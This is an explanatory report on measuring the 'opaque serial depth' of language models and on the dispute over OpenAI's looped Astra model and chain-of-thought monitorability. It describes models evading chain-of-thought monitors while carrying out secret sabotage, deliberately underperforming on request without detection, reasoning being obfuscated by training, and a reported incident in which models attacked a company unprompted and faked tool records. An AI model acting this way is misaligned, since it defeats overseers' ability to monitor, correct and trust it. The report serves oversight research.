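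Sheffield and colleagues counted the depth of Gemma 3 1B in more detail. The model has 22 layers that attend only to nearby text, each with a depth of 73, and four that attend to the whole text, each with a depth of 79. Choosing the output token adds 32, so the total is 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954. The quick formula gives 1,976. Google DeepMind's rules gave 4,490 for the same model, so a depth figure means little without its counting rules.

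Depth has grown slowly in models with published weights, roughly in proportion to the fourth root of the number of active weights. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to rise by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. None of the published models that reason in text had a depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues think the measure is useful despite its imperfections, mainly because of the gap between 17,000 and millions.

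### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Two recent Chinese models show how rough those edges can be. Kimi K3 contains layers that carry an unread state from token to token, which should make its depth grow with the length of the text. But some recurrent updates have a shortcut. In Mamba, the state follows h(t) = a·h(t − 1) + u. Two steps in a row, with values a₁, u₁ and a₂, u₂, give

a₂·(a₁·h + u₁) + u₂ = (a₂·a₁)·h + (a₂·u₁ + u₂),

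which has the same form as a single step. A circuit can therefore combine the steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and cover 131,072 steps in 17 rounds. Computers usually run Mamba one step at a time, but the definition uses the shallowest circuit, so its depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's.

Kimi K3's layers have a similar shortcut that takes more computation. The model's depth per layer is well above that of a standard transformer, but far below that of a model with no shortcut. Sheffield and colleagues consider this somewhat concerning, but less so than if the developers had reached the same depth by adding layers.

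The paper treats the high depth it calculates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a flaw in its own definition. Each of the model's 61 layers twice runs a small calculation that rescales a table of numbers until its rows and columns balance. Each run adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 100 × 2 × 61 = 12,200. But each run works on just 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't do hidden planning. Leaving these calculations out shortens the longest path by only 25%, presumably because other long computations run alongside them.

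Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a company could justify such an exception by disclosing only how much computation the step does and how many learned weights it has. That is reasonable for a case this clear, but it brings back some of the judgement that a number was supposed to replace. They also suggest making long paths count for less if little computation happens along them.

### DiffusionGemma

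What counts as readable made a difference of more than 25-fold for DiffusionGemma, a Google model that starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing from left to right. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the candidate tokens according to their probabilities. If the model gives "eight" a probability of 60% and "nine" 40%, the vector is a weighted average of the numbers that represent the two words.

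*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses the automatic program to compare DiffusionGemma with the ordinary Gemma 4 model it was adapted from.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read the states between revisions | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 | 28.6 |

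The highest figure assumes all 48 revisions. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce it to about a third.

To find out which figure was appropriate, Engels and colleagues let the vectors pass on only a few likely tokens per position. The model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests, whether the vectors kept the eight most likely tokens or every token with a probability above 3%. So the model didn't seem to need any finer information hidden in the vectors.

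They then used 800 real user prompts to check what the surviving tokens were. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the tokens matched or resembled the final text at the same position or a nearby one, even after the first revision. Most were early guesses at the answer. When they kept the top eight tokens instead, many had no clear connection to the text, especially in late revisions. These were probably noise, but Engels and colleagues could not rule out that they carried hidden reasoning.

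In tests, monitors were also about equally good at inferring facts about each of the two models' behaviour from its text. This may be partly because long answers span several blocks, which the model writes in order, so reasoning from one block to the next still passes through finished text.

Within a block, the final text can leave out steps that mattered. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence but replace every final digit 3 with the word "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it. In another test, the model had to state how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before explaining why. It first wrote 9, worked through the explanation later in the block, then went back and changed the answer to 8.

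Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, because it passes on states that never had a meaning in human language. They doubt that methods for interpreting internal states can fully replace written reasoning, and expect them to become less effective as models grow. Engels and colleagues also caution that their results depend on details of this model's design and training, and that heavy training on outcomes could make a future model's states much more opaque.

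The lower figure of 23,571 is therefore well supported for this version of DiffusionGemma, but it depends on the trained weights as well as the architecture. Developers would have to repeat the tests after further training, whereas the limit for a standard transformer stays the same whatever the weights.

### How much the limit proves

All the published depths are upper bounds, which suits a safety argument because the true depth can't be higher. But a high bound doesn't show that a model does long hidden reasoning, and comparing two bounds can mislead if one analyst looked harder for shortcuts.

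A low bound is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how much planning fits into a depth of 5,000. Developers can make a model more capable without changing its depth by training it to do in a single pass what used to take several written steps. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), recent leading models can already do enough without a chain of thought to cast doubt on the future of monitoring. Sheffield and colleagues recommend measuring this ability as well, but note that testers can't easily tell whether a model is unable to solve a problem without written reasoning or just isn't trying.

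Depth also doesn't measure how much work happens in parallel. If a thousand copies of a model shared internal states, they could explore far more than one copy could, without necessarily making the longest path much longer. Sheffield and colleagues suggest tracking the total computation that such a group can do without exchanging readable text.

The written reasoning may not reflect what the model is doing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the text lacks the necessary information, the information is there but nobody can understand it, or the monitor reads clear text and draws the wrong conclusion. Limited depth helps only with the first, and only in part, since a model could write down some intermediate results and leave out the ones that matter.

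A model could also hide reasoning in its chain of thought by encoding it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that a transformer can in principle do this undetectably, and expect that a model trained enough to do it would succeed. But they argue that this is hard for current models. In earlier tests on tasks that models could do well only with written reasoning, the models struggled to complete the task while hiding what they were doing from a monitor. Korbak and colleagues add that a chain of thought doesn't have to be complete to be useful as one layer of protection among several.

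Ordinary training can unintentionally make a model's written reasoning less informative. When developers reward only correct answers, nothing keeps the reasoning in clear English. Penalising suspicious reasoning can teach a model to conceal it. Some researchers therefore proposed penalising only bad outputs, but *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this can cause the same problem. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Because the answer depends on the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning also makes a rewarded answer more likely, so training reinforces it.

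That work describes two partial remedies, both changes to training, that gave a better combination of performance and monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training for monitorability improved it, even in models where it had already declined, but leaves open whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate evasion. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a check that is easy to run, in which another language model rates how legible the reasoning is and how much of the necessary reasoning it covers. These ratings could reveal a decline in monitorability, but they would not detect false reasoning that is legible and complete.

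The weakest premise may be that serious harm needs long reasoning. An AI agent that approves payments could let a fraudulent one through with a single token. Korbak and colleagues call it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think many do, particularly those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but expect more exceptions as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks. Sheffield and colleagues similarly argue that setting up an unauthorised copy of itself would require a model to develop a strategy and revise it as things go wrong.

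A safety argument based on monitoring therefore needs separate evidence about what a model can do without writing anything down. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) asks developers to show that their models "cannot cause catastrophes through single forward passes alone". The limit on depth makes this more plausible, but developers still have to establish it by testing.

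### Checking the premise from outside

Anyone can calculate the depth of a model whose design is public, but companies keep the designs of many leading models, including OpenAI's Astra, secret. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies publish the approximate depth of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This would include models that a company uses only internally.

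Outside evaluators would verify the figures, possibly without seeing the designs. Redwood Research suggests that it could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to report false statements to the evaluators. Companies would also publish their counting method, apply it to models with public weights, and preferably report their own models' depth as a multiple of the depth of one of those. For example, readers could interpret "twice the depth of Gemma 3 27B" without knowing how many layers the company's model has.

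Interviews would be a weaker check than the one for an ACAS Xu network, whose graph a reviewer can inspect directly. They could probably establish whether a model feeds internal states back into itself, since many engineers would know. They would be less reliable for smaller details, such as which stored states each layer can read. Those details matter because the limit disappears if even one path bypasses readable text and leads from the top of the stack to the bottom.

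## OpenAI's Astra and the dispute over recurrent depth

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth, which lets a model do more reasoning before it writes anything. Safety researchers objected within hours. About four hours after the story appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation graph was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". People outside OpenAI had to judge the model's depth without access to its design. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, along with its own measurements of how well monitors can read the model's reasoning.

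### What OpenAI has confirmed

*What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) attributes the claim about recurrent depth to one unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development. Pachocki did not deny it. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed back to Pachocki's post. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible, and that Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later.

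Other OpenAI employees denied that Astra reasons in "neuralese", a nickname for long reasoning in internal states that people can't read. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on the dispute, collects their posts. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought and later joined OpenAI, wrote that the day a leading company trains a large recurrent language model would be one of the darkest in the current AI era, and that this day had not come. He seems to have used "recurrent" for something more extreme than repeating a few layers.

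| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Astra repeats some of its layers | unnamed person quoted by The Information | OpenAI has not denied it |
| Astra's depth is at most twice GPT-4's | Pachocki | stated publicly, with no published outside check |
| Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's | OpenAI's tests | confirmed by OpenAI |
| Repeating layers caused much of the decline | some critics' suspicion | OpenAI disputes it |

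Pachocki's figure is useful because a ratio avoids some of the trouble with differing counting rules. But it is hard to interpret because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers. If GPT-4's depth were 5,160, the figure for the 60-layer example in the previous section, Astra's would be at most twice that, or 10,320. This is below the highest depth Sheffield and colleagues found among published models that reason in text.

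### How a looped transformer works

A looped transformer is the usual name for a model with recurrent depth. Suppose a model has 60 layers and repeats the middle 20. To choose each token, it does the following:

1. The first 20 layers turn the text so far into lists of numbers.
2. The middle 20 layers process those numbers.
3. The result goes back to the start of the middle 20, which process it again with the same weights. This happens for a chosen number of passes.
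4. After the last pass, the final 20 layers produce the scores for the next token.

With four passes through the loop, the input goes through 20 + 80 + 20 = 120 layers, although the model stores weights for only 60. Unrolling the loop gives an ordinary 120-layer transformer in which some layers have identical weights. Its graph has no cycles, and a 120-layer model without a loop could do everything it does. A rule against "recurrent" models would ban the looped model and allow the 120-layer one, even though both can do the same number of serial steps per token.

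A better rule would therefore limit the number of passes. The table applies the earlier estimate of 86 units of depth per layer.

| Passes through the middle block | Layers after unrolling | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 5,160 |
| 2 | 80 | 6,880 |
| 4 | 120 | 10,320 |
| 10 | 240 | 20,640 |
| 100 | 2,040 | 175,440 |

Looping lets a developer increase a model's depth without adding weights, by raising the number of passes. Without a loop, a 2,040-layer model would need 34 times as many weights as the 60-layer model. Depth has grown slowly in published models partly because adding layers has also meant adding weights, a constraint that looping removes.

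Long loops still take more time to run and can be hard to train. One researcher quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* thought training problems made something like 100 passes per token unlikely. That is a reasonable guess about Astra, but training problems are a poor safeguard for later models. The full-bandwidth transformer, which has a different kind of loop, stayed stable for 1,000 passes in one test.

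Recurrent depth is commercially attractive because a smaller, cheaper model can perform better. Running layers repeatedly takes about as much computation as running the same number of separate layers, so any savings have to come from elsewhere, such as storing fewer weights or writing shorter chains of thought. Shorter chains of thought also leave less text for a monitor to read.

### Two cases a simple count would miss

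A designer could let the model repeat its block until the result stops changing, so that hard questions get more passes than easy ones. The maximum number of passes then determines the depth. Reporting the average would understate how much unwritten reasoning the model can do, and a loop with no maximum would place no architectural limit on that reasoning. Developers may also be able to change the number of passes after training, so a reviewer has to check the settings in use as well as the design.

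A small change in what the model stores can add far more depth. If each pass in the four-pass model reads only what the same pass computed for earlier tokens, information can move up the unrolled stack but never back down, as in a standard transformer. If the designer instead saves memory by storing only the results of the last pass, the first pass for a new token can read what the fourth pass computed for the previous one. Each token then lets a path climb another 60 layers without going through text, so after 1,000 tokens the depth is about 5 million.

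Both versions make four passes per token, but only the first keeps the limit on unwritten reasoning. Pachocki's statement doesn't specify whether the count covers paths from token to token. Other employees' denials make such a path in Astra unlikely, but they are weaker evidence than a graph a reviewer can inspect.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals substantially less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One set of tests measures controllability, a model's ability to shape its written reasoning on request. Each task gives the model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. Low scores are reassuring, because a model that can't follow such instructions probably can't disguise its reasoning either.

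| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures are for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, because longer ones are harder to control. In one example, Astra was told not to think about a trivia question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk, then answered the question correctly. Recalling a fact takes little reasoning, so this doesn't show that Astra could hide a long calculation.

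Astra can also do more without writing anything. The UK AI Security Institute estimated how long a person would need to solve the mathematics problems that Astra can solve this way. OpenAI says that time has increased perhaps tenfold. *Astra is hard to monitor* puts it at about 30 minutes, compared with the 5 to 9 minutes that general progress would have suggested. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result.

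In tests that didn't ask Astra to hide anything, most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of which were empty. In three test settings, the gap between the two models largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length. The gap remained in two others, one about destructive actions and one about medical questions. In these, OpenAI had changed something that influenced Astra's answer, but the chain of thought contained a plausible reason that didn't mention the change.

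OpenAI then told Astra to complete a coding task while secretly carrying out sabotage, such as disabling a monitor. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought. A sensitive monitor that also had access to Astra's actions caught nearly every attempt. The system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes failed to give the sabotage the highest priority, the level that alerts the security team at once.

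A model's actions are less informative when it deliberately does badly on a test, since a deliberate failure can look like a genuine one. Astra could fail deliberately on request without being detected, even by monitors designed to catch it. But it couldn't hide reasoning that it needed to write down. When OpenAI gave it a secret mathematics problem alongside its main task, a monitor looking for such problems always found the working. This supports the premise that a model of limited depth must leave traces of long reasoning, at least for mathematics.

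The weaker chain of thought also affects other safety results. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. The monitoring was based partly on the chain of thought, so a model with a less revealing one might get fewer flags without behaving better. Tests based only on actions avoid this problem. In one such test, Sol attacked a planted, off-limits target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did.

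All these figures are for the September model, not the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why the cause is unsettled

OpenAI found that controllability rose as Astra went through reinforcement learning, a pattern earlier models had not shown. It is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture don't explain the rise, and fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training.

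Extra passes through the loop should mainly help a model solve problems without writing, which is a different ability from controlling what it writes. An OpenAI study by Pachocki and others, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), distinguishes the two abilities. Some architectural changes and better initial training on text improve unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. So looping could have contributed to Astra's shorter chains of thought even if it had nothing to do with the jump from 16.1% to 60.9%.

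*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large for growing capability alone to explain. It suggests other causes, including indirect training pressure and training text about how companies monitor chains of thought. It also points out that the drop is concentrated in tests where candid reasoning could count against the model. If so, looping is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because extra depth should also shorten reasoning that could not count against the model.

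The best evidence would come from comparing two models trained the same way, one with the loop and one without. Outsiders can't run that comparison for Astra without knowing its design. The cause of the decline matters for policy, because a limit on depth can't reverse a decline that comes mostly from better training. In its study, OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

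### The objections

Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the Redwood Research paper on depth, wrote that the reported change "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt accepted that Astra's loop seemed limited, but worried mainly that OpenAI would extend it until models reasoned almost entirely in internal states.

In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without human direction. Greenblatt helped investigate and relied heavily on the models' chains of thought. The models had also faked records of the tools they used. Greenblatt argued that if they had been able to do enough reasoning without writing it down, they could have constructed an elaborate false account that investigators would struggle to detect. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that moving away from readable reasoning after such an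 incident would be the wrong direction.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote before Pachocki's reply that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines" in the industry. The industry certainly had an understanding of some kind. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, had advised developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning (*FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2026). But "redline" seems too strong for what OpenAI has acknowledged, because the advice applied only "all else equal" and a model with twice GPT-4's depth still needs to write out long reasoning.

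The complaint about disclosure is stronger. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to report changes of this kind. The public instead learned of the reported change from a leak.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the effects of AI at the AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. His concern applies even if Astra is safe, because if looping makes models cheaper, each company has a reason to add passes, and one that holds back may lose customers. Kokotajlo's colleague Thomas Larsen called the news "very bad if true", then welcomed Pachocki's figure as evidence of only a minor increase in depth. He still urged companies to go no further until they have much better ways to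 align and interpret models.

### The case for OpenAI

The simplest defence of looping is that developers have always been free to add layers, and nobody treated a moderately deeper transformer as a crisis. If Pachocki's figure is right, looping has had a similar effect. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but the prospect of many more loops seemed "super bad" to him. His opinion does not commit Google DeepMind.

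Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued, more radically, that reading chains of thought was always too fragile to be a lasting safeguard. He said companies that organise their safety plans around it may neglect methods that could still work on the next generation of models. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, agreed that the goal should be monitoring by any effective means, and predicted that tools for reading internal states would match or beat chain-of-thought monitoring within a year. Greenblatt doubted this, and noted that such tools could also do better simply because chains of thought had become useless.

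Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied to Achiam that the eventual failure of a safeguard is no reason to break it early, especially without a replacement. This seems right as long as keeping the safeguard requires little sacrifice. Achiam's point is a good reason to develop alternatives, but it doesn't justify extra depth. OpenAI itself still depends on chain-of-thought monitoring, and on the day of the leak it promised more of it for the new model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

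Pachocki defends the safeguard but expects it to weaken. In the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), published three days after the release, he wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing" because models increasingly mix reasoning with communication and tool use, are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing.

### What companies could disclose

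Redwood Research published its disclosure proposal a week after Astra's release. Under the proposal, companies would report depth figures and have outsiders check them. They would also report whether agents exchange internal states or share memories that people can't read, since depth figures can largely miss such channels.

To help answer the question Astra left open, a company could also estimate how much a new design improves a model's performance without a chain of thought, and compare this with the improvement in its overall performance. If performance without a chain of thought improved much more than past trends predict, the design or training method would deserve scrutiny.

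Outside experts would review the evidence on monitoring regularly, for example every six months, and run their own tests. They would first ask a model to evade its monitor, then use optimised prompts, and finally train the model to evade. Training matters because a model might deliberately do badly when only asked. OpenAI's published findings rest largely on instructing Astra to evade monitoring.

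Companies would also publish a policy that defines which architectures raise concern and what evidence would justify using one. People disagree about what it should promise. One contributor to *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online debate, would accept a promise to keep models sufficiently monitorable but prefers a promise not to train neuralese models, because companies compete so fiercely.

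Reviewers can apply a limit on architecture before training, without agreeing on how to measure monitorability. But OpenAI could have stayed within a limit of twice GPT-4's depth and still released a model whose reasoning is much harder to monitor. A promise about monitorability would cover that decline whatever its cause, provided the tests are good enough to detect it. The two promises guard against different failures, so a company could reasonably make both.
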